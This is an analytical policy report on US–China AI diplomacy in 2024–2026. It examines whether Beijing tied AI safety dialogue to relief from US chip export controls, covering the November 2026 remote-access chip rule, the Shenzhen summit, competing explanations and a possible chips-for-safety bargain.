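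Better evidence would separate the two readings:

| Evidence | If Beijing had stopped asking | If Washington kept the subject off the table |
|---|---|---|
| Draft agendas for the New York talks | China did not propose the controls | China proposed them and the Americans refused |
| A later account by a negotiator, or a leak | No request | A request and a refusal |
| A US offer to license HBM or chipmaking equipment | China delays imports, as with the H200 | China buys as much as it can |
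| Later Chinese complaints in the AI dialogue | About new controls only | About the old controls as well |

The draft agendas would be the best evidence, but governments rarely release them. They are more likely to leak, as the HBM request did in 2025.

### No public linkage

The AI talks of 2026, up to and including the September agreement, do not reach grade 1 on the scale of linkage. China is not known to have protested against the controls in those talks or asked to discuss them. The commerce ministry's attack on the MATCH Act was a protest about chip technology, but the reports do not link it to AI safety. A private request in New York would raise the grade to 2 only if He made it as part of the AI discussion rather than the trade talks.

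The September agreement is also good evidence that Beijing did not make relief from the chip controls a precondition for talks (grade 3). Greer said publicly on 20 September that the controls were excluded, and within a week China had agreed to a regular dialogue and an incident channel. If Beijing had insisted on relief first, it would have had to refuse both.

Washington cleared the H200 sales in the same period in which Trump and Xi agreed to hold AI talks. The timing fits an unspoken exchange in which Beijing agreed to talks in return for chips, which would be close to grade 4. But neither government has described it that way, and Chinese customs officers then stopped the chips at the border, which would be odd if Beijing had bargained for them.

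## The chip rule and the Shenzhen summit of November 2026

China made no public complaint about the chip controls when it agreed to the AI dialogue in September 2026. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen. The next round of the dialogue was also due that month. If Beijing wanted to make its cooperation on AI risk depend on chips, it now had a new reason to object and two meetings it could call off.

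### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips had been renting them in other countries. They could legally pay by the hour for chips in places such as Thailand and Malaysia, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026). *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that put this rented capacity at nearly a third of China's advanced computing power.

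Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. The Commerce Department sees a high risk that chips sent to these five countries will end up in China illegally, Xinhua reported. Sales to buyers whose parent company is headquartered in the United States are exempt, but the exporter has to report them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

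The rule also directly covers rented computing power, wherever the data centre is. Exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company can't avoid the licence requirement by renting through a foreign subsidiary, because the location of the parent company's headquarters counts too.

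"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 scores roughly 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, that many chips would need more than ten years to reach the US regulatory threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough for ordinary business use, but not enough to train a leading model. The limit applies to the combined total of linked data centres, so a company can't avoid it by splitting the work between them.

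Morrison Foerster notes that the rule took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The department is accepting public comments until 19 January, so it may still change the details.

The rule has some large gaps. Stan, citing Bloomberg, reports that Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States and can use foreign data centres for systems that recommend content.

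### Why Washington acted that week

Washington had domestic reasons to issue the rule, although the timing makes it look like a message to Xi. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access to chips, the Global Times reported at the time. A few days before the rule came out, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

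Those critics had just gained a powerful argument. According to Stanciuc, Jensen Huang, the industry's best-known opponent of chip controls, had resigned as head of Nvidia the week before over a relationship with a woman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Dille (2026) notes in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* that the rule was the government's first policy response to the scandal. Officials could still have waited until Trump was home from Shenzhen. They evidently thought that the meeting would survive, or that waiting would do more political harm than losing it.

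The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule that the Commerce Department issued, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen the bureau issue a rule written elsewhere.

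Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the AI dialogue for the United States. On 10 November he told an audience in New York that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His department's chip rule came out six days later. If Chinese negotiators wanted to complain about the rule in the dialogue, they would be talking to the department that had drafted it.

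### Two protests on 17 November

China's foreign and commerce ministries both responded the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a question about the rule, and the commerce ministry issued a statement, which appeared in the Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

| | Foreign ministry | Commerce ministry |
|---|---|---|
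| Main complaint | Economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" | Arbitrary interference in Chinese companies' trade with other countries |
| The leaders' agreement | The rule runs counter to "common understandings" between the two sides | The rule departs from the "important consensus" of the two heads of state |
| Threat | "Necessary steps" | "Countermeasures" if the United States persists |
| Request | None | Resolve differences through consultation |
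| AI safety or the AI dialogue | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

"Long-arm jurisdiction" is China's term for the United States applying its laws to people and companies abroad. The complaint fits the chip rule better than it fits most others, because the rule can stop a Malaysian data centre from serving a Chinese customer.

The last row of the table is based on English reports in state media, and the ministries' Chinese statements may have been longer. But Xinhua and the Global Times are unlikely to have left out a threat to the AI dialogue, since it would have been the most newsworthy part of either statement. The reporter's question to Guo had also already raised AI, because it quoted the rule's official title, which refers to "super intelligence", meaning AI.

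The commerce ministry's omission is more telling. Its spokesperson He Yadong had announced in September that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue as part of the trade consultations, according to Securities Times' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). The ministry was therefore involved in both the AI dialogue and the trade talks, and could easily have warned that the rule would damage both.

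Neither ministry said which agreement Washington had broken. They probably meant an unwritten bargain behind the trade truce, under which Washington holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps exporting critical minerals. Stan, again citing Bloomberg, adds that American officials had been complaining about slow deliveries of rare-earth magnets, so each government could accuse the other of breaking the bargain first. The ministries are less likely to have meant the September AI agreement, since neither government's published terms include a promise about chips.

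### The meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November as planned. The main Chinese account is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for more cooperation, along with farm products and energy. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship.

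Xi had said much the same about AI eight weeks earlier. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that he called for safeguards and human control at the White House on 24 September. The new chip rule had not changed his public position on AI risk, and he had not added a complaint to it.

American accounts claim more specific results. The two leaders agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which also reports Trump saying they discussed superintelligence without defining it precisely. Trump did not mean international rules by "guardrails", since he rejected global regulation of AI the same day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

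Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. That would go well beyond the commitment Biden and Xi made in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. But AsiaOne reported that in the same interview he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second version is much narrower, because most uses of AI in war, such as picking out a single vehicle as a target, are not major actions. Xinhua did not mention military decisions. Xi's phrase about human control could cover them, but it could equally mean keeping civilian AI systems from escaping their operators' control.

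Neither government's account mentions an exchange about the chip rule. Bessent came closest when he told CNBC that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy, after Trump had taken a "very firm line". He may have meant that Trump had been firm with Xi in Shenzhen, or only in setting the policy. AsiaOne noted that Bessent also called the trade discussion "robust" but gave no details.

In the Chinese account, Xi asked the two sides to "address each other's concerns" on trade, which could be a polite reference to the rule. Beijing was willing to publish sharper remarks, since the same account includes Xi's warning that the United States should avoid "major setbacks" over Taiwan. Either Xi did not press Trump on chips, or he did and his officials chose to keep it private, though they had made his objections public after Woodside and Lima.

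### No confirmed November round

In September the White House had promised the next exchange on AI "by November 2026", while the Chinese government had said "in November 2026", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese wording was stricter, since only a meeting in November would satisfy it.

Beijing disclosed little about the arrangements. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning suggested asking the responsible Chinese department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026).

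The best public indication of the Chinese agenda is 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side had told the account that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. The commentary suggests three:

- common categories and levels of AI risk, including what counts as a serious loss of control
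- which incidents each country must report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if it fails to
- a wider framework for AI governance in which China takes a full part and more countries have a say.

Chips are not on the list. The third item could include the old complaint about "exclusive groups", but it concerns who writes the rules for AI, not who may buy processors. The first two items would take substantial work, and the second goes further than the September agreement, in which neither government publicly accepted any deadline or penalty.

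The round was still pending when the rule came out. On 17 November, Stan expected the two governments to hold it around the time of the summit. A week later, a caption in Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article on the Chinese news site Caixin, still described the dialogue as scheduled for November.

There is no known report that the November round took place, so it is not publicly known who attended or whether China raised the chip rule there.

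Officials may have met quietly, perhaps during the summit, and may announce the meeting later, as they did with the first round. The governments may also have decided to count the presidents' conversation as the promised "exchange", though that would stretch the term. Or the round may have been delayed, as the second Geneva round was in 2024.

Beijing could also have postponed it in protest, which would be the most important fact in this episode, but there is no evidence that it did. Beijing publicly announced its suspension of arms control talks in 2024. An unannounced boycott could have punished Washington only if Chinese officials had explained it privately.

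### Countermeasures and further controls

China was also not known to have taken countermeasures by early December. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), published in the Global Times on 30 November, recalled the commerce ministry's protest but mentioned no retaliation. A state newspaper would have had good reason to report retaliation in an article about American chip policy, though it could have missed a minor or unannounced measure.

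After the Busan summit, China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony, three minerals used in electronics and weapons, to the United States. The suspension was due to end on 27 November, Stan notes, so Beijing could have brought back the ban by doing nothing. It is unclear from the reports on the chip dispute whether the ban returned.

In 2025, China had retaliated against the Affiliates Rule within ten days, but eighteen days after the new chip rule, Guo was still making only general objections. China may have been waiting for the presidents' next meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where AsiaOne expected them to discuss the tariff truce. Any retaliation over chips would have put the truce at risk.

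Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said on 29 November that the United States would tighten its chip export controls if it confirmed that some of its most advanced chips had reached China. Tao reports that he also promised stricter procedures for selling the next generation of chips.

### How much the test proves

China protested against the rule on Tuesday, and Xi discussed AI risk with Trump on Thursday. This is good evidence that Beijing did not require relief from the controls, or even a pause in new ones, before Xi would talk about AI. It is stronger in one respect than the evidence from September, because Washington had only kept existing controls out of the talks then, whereas in November it added new ones just before a meeting.

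The summit was a poor occasion for a boycott. Xi was hosting the Asia-Pacific leaders, and snubbing Trump would have spoiled his own event. The two men also had tariffs, minerals and Taiwan to discuss, so Xi had many reasons to meet Trump that had nothing to do with AI. The November round of the dialogue would have been a much better test of whether China would refuse AI talks over chips, because Beijing could have cancelled it with little diplomatic damage and Washington would have understood why. It is not yet known whether that round went ahead. For now, the episode shows that China would not give up a summit over chips, but leaves open whether it would give up a meeting of AI negotiators.

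The public record doesn't reach grade 1 on the scale of linkage. The two ministries treated the rule as a trade dispute. Both protested against the controls, and the commerce ministry also asked for consultations and threatened countermeasures. Xi spoke about AI risk but didn't publicly mention chips. An account of the November round could raise the grade to 1 or 2 if it shows that Chinese officials complained about the rule there, or to 3 if it shows that they stayed away because of it.

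## What Beijing sought: the explanations tested against the cases

By early December 2026, Chinese officials had complained about technology denial for years, but there was no confirmed case of them making cooperation on AI safety depend on relief from export controls. The table compares the seven cases, graded on a scale from 1 (a protest for the record) to 4 (an offer to trade).

| Case and forum | Who spoke | Wording | Grade | US response | Result |
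|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful-uses resolution, UN First Committee, 2021–2026 | Chinese diplomats | "undue restrictions on exports to developing countries" | None to 1 (2 on weapons controls) | Opposed it and denied the problem | Four resolutions, no standing UN process |
| Geneva AI talks, May 2024 | Foreign ministry delegation | US "restrictions and suppression" in AI | 1 | Called the controls non-negotiable beforehand | No second round under Biden |
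| Expert meetings and articles, 2019–2026 | Scholars, many at state-linked institutes | Controls destroy trust and divide researchers | None to 1, once close to 2 | None from officials | Meetings continued |
| UN statements on AI, 2023–2026 | Ambassadors and ministers | "technological hegemony" | Mostly 1 | Mostly did not reply | Consensus on a milder text |
| Trade talks, 2025 | He Lifeng's team, reportedly | Relief on high-bandwidth memory | Outside the scale | Kept the memory control, traded others | One-year truce on newer restrictions |
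| AI dialogue, May–September 2026 | He Lifeng's team | Nothing public about the controls | None | Said the controls were excluded | Dialogue and incident channel |
| Chip rule and Shenzhen summit, November 2026 | Two ministries, then Xi | "Countermeasures" over chips, "human control" of AI | None | Kept the rule | Leaders met, next AI round unconfirmed |

What Chinese officials said varied greatly by forum. At the UN they spoke often and in general terms, to governments that could not license chip exports. In the trade talks they reportedly named one component, in private, while China was withholding magnets that American factories needed. In the talks on AI risk they published one sentence of protest in 2024 and none in 2026, although Washington had added controls on memory and equipment in between.

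The seven cases are not independent tests. The foreign ministry was behind three of them and part of a fourth, and He Lifeng led the Chinese side in two. The silences of 2025 and 2026 also came around summits that Beijing wanted to go well.

### The report of a refusal in Geneva

The Economist's *MAD problem* (2026) cites people familiar with the Geneva talks as saying that Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its controls on advanced chips. That would make China's position a precondition (grade 3), well above grade 1.

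There are good reasons not to take this literally. Keaten and Chan noted that the White House's readout described an exchange of views on safety, and McGuire mentions only complaints, not an ultimatum. Within six months, Beijing had agreed in principle to a second round and accepted the statement on nuclear weapons, without receiving any relief on chips.

But Beijing sometimes breaks off talks for unrelated reasons. According to The Economist, it ended climate discussions in 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. A partial refusal could reconcile the accounts. The Chinese delegates may have described their country's general approach to safety, enough for a polite readout, but declined to discuss the extreme risks the Americans had come to talk about. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, by a participant in Track 2 meetings, reports private American complaints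 that the Geneva discussion did not seriously engage with those risks.

Grade 1 is still the best reading of the public record. If the delegates did set a precondition at the talks, their government dropped it within months.

### Six explanations

There are at least six plausible reasons for Chinese officials to bring up the controls, and each would lead one to expect different behaviour.

| If Beijing wanted… | Wording | Forum | Persistence | Willingness to trade |
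|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief from the controls | Names products or rules | Wherever it has leverage | Until it gets relief | High |
| A closed topic reopened | Asks for a meeting or agenda item | Any meeting with US officials | Fades once another channel opens | Low, since a hearing is enough |
| The controls to look illegitimate | Rights, fairness, developing countries | Public, with many states | Years, whatever Washington does | None |
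| To stop "safety" from justifying controls | Attacks safety as a pretext | Mainly talks on AI risk | Grows as Americans call for limits | None |
| To avoid technical commitments | Vague, and takes up time | Only talks on AI risk | Whenever Americans ask for details | None, even for a good price |
| Only to repeat a standard protest | Set phrases | Everywhere | Constant | None |

### Relief, or at least a hearing

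China certainly wanted some relief from the export controls. Its reported request for memory chips was for a specific product and went to people who could grant it, at a time when China had something to offer. Bargaining with minerals also brought results that year, which the White House acknowledged when it relaxed chip sales, according to *Market opens for Nvidia and AMD GPUs following a White House meeting*. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) describes how, by the end of 2025, the Trump administration was holding back new export controls and sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting the trade truce. Protests in AI meetings had achieved nothing comparable.

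Beijing gave up even less for some of the relief, because American companies paid for it. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman 2026) reports that Trump first demanded 20% of the revenue from certain chip sales to China and settled for 15% after negotiating with Nvidia's chief executive. Since Nvidia was already paying to sell these chips, China had little reason to offer safety commitments in exchange for them.

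Beijing's treatment of those chips is the main evidence against this explanation. When Trump approved the H200 in December 2025, Chinese authorities reportedly planned to limit purchases and to exclude some approved chips from subsidy programmes, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, argues that Chinese leaders will accept worse chips for a time to avoid permanent dependence on the United States. His argument and Trivium China's similar reading are convincing for finished processors but not for memory or chipmaking equipment.

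Beijing may also care more about preventing new controls than about removing old ones. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said after the Shenzhen summit that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls", according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). She thinks Chinese officials blame the latest curbs on divisions inside the administration and see Trump as their best hope of containing them. That would explain why Xi was so warm in public two days after his ministries threatened countermeasures.

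Wanting relief from the export controls is a good explanation for why Beijing raised them in trade talks, but it doesn't explain well why Beijing raised them in AI talks. Nobody at the AI talks in Geneva could have granted relief, and China agreed to the 2026 dialogue without it.

A more modest aim was to reopen discussion of the controls, which the Biden administration refused to bargain over. Any meeting with its officials was a chance to raise them, as China did in Geneva. Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* notes that export controls had become a main sticking point in the trade negotiations by the summer of 2025. By then, China no longer needed the AI talks to raise the subject.

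The autumn of 2026 is harder to explain this way. Greer said the controls were excluded from the New York talks, so China again had a reason to raise them in the AI dialogue, as it had in Geneva. It may have done so privately, but it published no protest.

### The audience in other countries

China can't have expected its speeches at the UN to produce export licences, yet from 2021 to 2026, through several changes in American policy, it used them to describe the controls as a wrong done to developing countries. The best explanation is that China wanted to make the controls look illegitimate. This may also explain why the foreign ministry published its protest after Geneva, even though it had already made its point to the Americans there in person.

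The talks with Washington posed a problem for this strategy. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese analysts worry that an arrangement between the two powers would weaken China's claim to speak for poorer countries. A public complaint about American restrictions would have helped show those countries that China had not changed sides. Lim (2026) gives a related reason in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, which is that Beijing wants an equal role in setting AI standards. Neither aim requires Washington to concede anything on chips.

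But China passed up good opportunities to win over other governments. The world's press covered Xi's visit to Washington and the Shenzhen summit, yet neither official Chinese account of the leaders' talks mentioned the controls. On those occasions, Beijing evidently put good relations with Trump first. Its campaign at the UN had also failed to reduce the number of states voting against it.

Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, suggests that China's concern about AI safety is a performance meant "to make the Americans look bad", The Economist reports. The statement on nuclear weapons is a counterexample because it made both governments look responsible.

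### Safety as a pretext

Washington officially justifies the controls by citing China's military and its human rights record, not the risk of AI accidents, but by 2026 some Americans were connecting the two. According to Domino Theory, Anthropic argued in a policy memo that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush their releases and both governments would hesitate to regulate. Bessent said he doubted that the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were ahead. On this reasoning, withholding chips is itself a safety measure, so a Chinese official who agreed that advanced AI was very dangerous could be helping to make the case for the controls.

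The Economist describes a fear among Chinese commentators, close to paranoia, that American laboratories use safety concerns to control how AI develops. When American AI leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, Chinese state media spoke of a "Cold War playbook", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026).

This explanation fits the timing poorly, because most of the criticism dates from 2026 and concerns proposals to slow down AI, not chips. China's summary of the Geneva talks did not call safety a pretext. Fu Cong's speech of October 2024 and the foreign ministry's protest of November 2026 did accuse Washington of misusing *national security*, but that is an older complaint that China also makes about telecoms equipment and investment.

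Beijing's worry about limits on AI is probably genuine, but it became prominent too late to explain why China began bringing up the export controls. It may help explain why China stopped bringing them up in the AI talks. SCSP notes that before Xi's visit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Beijing had less need to guard against limits on AI when the American president opposed them.

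### Avoiding commitments

Complaining about chips can also use up meeting time that would otherwise go to awkward details, and China has a motive for doing so. According to McGuire, Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have blamed concessions to Washington for part of the Soviet decline. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told The Economist that the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century have made Chinese officials wary of agreements that could lock their country into second place.

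American accounts of Geneva fit this explanation, particularly if the Chinese delegation lacked people who could discuss technical questions. The other cases fit it badly. China complained about the controls far more at the UN, where nobody asked it for technical commitments, and it agreed to the incident channel in 2026 without publicly raising chips. It could also avoid commitments without mentioning chips, by insisting that the UN should decide or agreeing only to vague wording.

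Still, this explanation has not had a hard test. The incident channel and the nuclear statement required China to give up little, and there is no public sign that American negotiators have asked for a major concession, such as inspections. If they do, and the Chinese side suddenly raises chips again, the explanation will be much more plausible.

### A standard protest

Bureaucratic routine would account for a good deal of the evidence. Chinese diplomats work from approved language, and the Geneva delegation repeated a complaint that Xi had made by telephone six weeks earlier. Reports by Xinhua and the Global Times show that the two ministries that protested against the chip rule in November 2026 used nearly the same text. Both accused Washington, in the same order, of stretching the concept of national security, abusing export controls, and interfering in trade between China and other countries.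 Officials could make such a protest without a strategy behind it, since anyone who left it out might have to explain why.

But habit explains the wording of Beijing's protests better than their timing. Habit alone would have put the complaint everywhere, yet somebody decided to leave it out of the Chinese accounts of Xi's meetings with Trump in Busan, Washington and Shenzhen. Habit also doesn't explain the specific request for memory chips.

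### Which explanations can be true together

Most of these explanations are compatible. A diplomat can repeat a standard phrase while also wanting relief from the export controls and hoping that other countries hear the message. The fear that safety will become a pretext gives China another reason to avoid technical commitments, because others could use test results or admissions of danger to argue for new controls.

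The explanations conflict mainly over whether Beijing wanted relief from the export controls or wanted to avoid safety commitments. A government that badly wanted chips would welcome an offer to trade them for safety measures, but the same offer would embarrass a government trying to escape those measures. Within the Chinese state, chipmakers and the commerce ministry may want components, while military planners may be determined to avoid constraints.

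The explanations fit the seven cases best in combination, with China using each forum for a different purpose. It sought relief in the trade talks, argued against the legitimacy of the controls at the UN, and made a standard protest in Geneva when Washington offered no better place to make it. This explains both the specific request of 2025 and the silence in the AI talks of 2026. The explanation would need revising if a record of the Geneva meeting confirmed that the Chinese side had refused to discuss safety, because that would be more than a standard protest.

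### Four American readings

McGuire argues that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get technology. He is right that Beijing wants technology, and a Chinese think tank did use a safety forum this way when it asked for Anthropic's Mythos model at a Track 2 meeting. The official record supports him less. The Chinese government made its clearest request for technology in trade talks, and in 2026 it accepted an AI dialogue on roughly the terms he had recommended, with export controls left out. He could reply that Beijing is waiting to raise them later, and the next rounds will show whether it is.

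He proposes tightening the controls until the American lead grows from eight months to 18 or 24. He expects a frightened Beijing would then want limits on American AI and would keep its own promises for fear of being caught. But he also says an agreement with China today would be impossible to verify. A longer lead would not open Chinese laboratories to inspectors, so his plan relies on American AI becoming good enough to detect cheating from outside.

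Singer thinks the two sides came to Geneva to discuss different things, and the differing descriptions of the Woodside agreement support him. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese participants in Track 2 meetings used "AI safety" to cover existing problems, including American chip restrictions and rules on content and copyright. The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", which helps explain this broad usage, and the Chinese delegates may not have thought they were changing the subject. Singer's reading explains less about the UN speeches, where there was no such confusion.

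Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, argues that technology denial makes safety talks harder. Responding to Anthropic's memo, and partly to its language, he wrote that a strategy that publicly presents Chinese progress as the result of theft and loopholes "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier", according to Domino Theory. The cases support a weak version of this argument. New controls did not stop China from going to Geneva, agreeing to the nuclear statement or discussing AI in Shenzhen. They may well have made the talks shallower, but so did the quarrel over Taiwan and the end of Biden's term, and these effects are difficult to separate.

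Sebastian Mallaby blames the controls for a larger loss, the chance to recruit China to help keep powerful AI from terrorists and rogue states. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, recorded with McGuire, he said Washington had to choose in 2022 between seeking that help and holding China back. McGuire answered that the Biden administration had considered joint management and rejected it because it thought a large American lead was safer. He said the administration also did not expect China to cooperate in good faith, an expectation that can no longer be tested.

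Mallaby bases his optimism on an eight-day visit to China, where people raised AI safety with him unprompted. He told The Wire China that he had about 30 conversations and did not consider them an exhaustive survey. His Chinese translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but acceleration. The visit is decent evidence that educated Chinese people worry about AI, but weak evidence of what agreements their government would sign.

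### The terms of chips for safety

Mallaby supported the controls in January 2023 and would not give them up unilaterally now. He told The Wire China that loosening them as a "sweetener" for a safety agreement would be "a trade worth considering". Under his proposal, both governments would review AI models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines. They would also stop companies from publishing the weights of powerful models, the numbers that let anyone who downloads them run a model independently. In return, Washington would sell China more of what it now withholds.

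What Washington could offer varies a good deal in value and in how easily it could be withdrawn:

| Concession | Value to China | How quickly Washington could take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Rented computing power abroad | Useful for training models, but never under Chinese control | At once, if providers know who their customers are |
| Finished processors, such as the H200 | A large boost for AI companies, but a rival to Huawei | New sales at once, but delivered chips keep working |
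| High-bandwidth memory | Lets Huawei finish more of its own chips | New sales at once, but buyers can stockpile |
| Chipmaking equipment | Lets China make more chips itself | Slowly, because installed machines keep producing |

On the podcast, McGuire estimated that stopping chip exports would take a few years to have an effect, whereas an American cloud provider could cut off a Chinese customer immediately. Mallaby objected that providers may not know which accounts are Chinese. Even so, rented computing power is the safest thing for Washington to trade, and relief from the November 2026 rule would be one way to offer it. But Beijing is trying to escape dependence on services that the United States can switch off. China would value memory and equipment more, and those are much harder to take back.

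China could also go back on its side of the bargain. It could stop sharing test results or warning of incidents at any time. It could also honour a ban on publishing weights for two years, receive the chips and then allow a single dangerous release, which nobody could recall. Washington would therefore want to deliver in small instalments, each conditional on China's conduct so far. This works tolerably well for processors but badly for chipmaking equipment, because one shipment can matter for years.

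Beijing also has reason to fear being cheated. According to Geopolitechs, Chinese observers doubt that American promises will last, since Congress or the next president could undo them, and some worry that Washington would later use China's concessions as evidence that China was not complying. They can point to Washington's reversal over the H20 chip in 2025.

### Whether anyone could check compliance

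China could check American compliance by counting the chips that arrive, but the United States would find it much harder to check China's. A thorough "white-box" inspection would let outsiders examine a model's weights, code and training data. Chinese experts fear that this would become a channel for espionage, and according to Geopolitechs, Beijing would probably regard it as crossing a red line. A "black-box" promise, without that access, would be easier to accept but difficult to verify.

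The Economist mentions a middle way, in which governments report on the activity of their data centres to an international umpire modelled on the agency that monitors nuclear material. These reports could reveal a very large training run, but they would not show whether the finished model was safe. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University also warns that data for monitoring safety is hard to separate from data that helps a rival build better AI.

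McGuire overstates the difficulty, however, when he says any agreement would be impossible to verify. Anyone can check online whether a Chinese company has published a powerful model's weights. This is the easiest part of Mallaby's proposal to verify, and it addresses his main worry, that criminals or terrorists will obtain such a model.

Ending the open publication of AI models would also hurt China commercially. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write that Chinese companies publish nearly all their models to win users at home and abroad, and that Beijing would see pressure to stop as a disguised attempt to make them less competitive. They add that Washington encourages American companies to publish models too, so it would be asking China to stop something it promotes at home.

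China might also restrict such models for its own reasons, in which case Washington would be making concessions for something China would have done anyway. Mallaby told The Wire China that a Chinese chief executive was unsure how much longer companies could keep publishing their models. Mallaby still wants an agreement, because China could restrict a dangerous model at home while letting companies release it abroad.

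### Is the bargain worth making?

The trade would give China more computing power before anyone knew whether it would keep its word. McGuire objects that Washington would have to hope both that China complied and that it did not turn its stronger AI against the United States. The gain could be large, as he expects China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American companies in 2026. Mallaby answers that China was only six months behind, so the controls were achieving little. But a short lag between the best models doesn't show that computing power is unimportant, because a country with more chips can also run more copies of a model, including copies that attack computer networks.

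The full bargain looks poor for the United States, because China would receive memory or equipment that is hard to take back in return for promises that are mostly difficult to verify. A smaller exchange, such as temporary access to rented chips in return for a visible halt to publishing the most dangerous models, would be much safer, though it might not interest Beijing.

MacCarthy and Schonander reject the idea of a trade. They want technical experts to compare methods and each country to adopt the ones it finds useful, without waiting for the other. They also say that Washington should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese models, which would amount to another form of export control. This approach avoids nearly all the problems of checking and reversal, because there is no bargain to keep. But neither country would take steps, such as slowing down, that are worth taking only if the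 other does the same.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, propose using a threat instead of a reward to secure a slowdown. They think China will never accept a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, so they argue that Washington should be ready to sharply restrict trade to get a mutual slowdown. Trade restrictions are easier to lift and restore than chips are to recall. But in 2025 China responded to restrictions by restricting minerals that American industry could not do without, and Washington made concessions.

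### No Chinese offer on record

No public record shows a Chinese official offering safety commitments in return for chips. The closest is Singer's unattributed remark about a deal rejected in 2024. The officials who reportedly asked for memory chips in 2025 did so as part of a trade deal. Even the refusal The Economist describes was a demand for relief before any discussion, with no offer of a commitment afterwards.

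Beijing did not enforce relief from chip export controls as a condition for the dialogue. Bloomberg's headline of 31 August 2026, *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*, is easy to misread as saying that it did. Whatever the "terms" were, the dialogue began three weeks later without such relief.

An offer could have stayed secret, but probably not for long. American opponents of a deal would have had the same reason to leak it as the people who told the press about the memory request. It is also unclear why China would have made an offer, since it could trade minerals for chip concessions instead.
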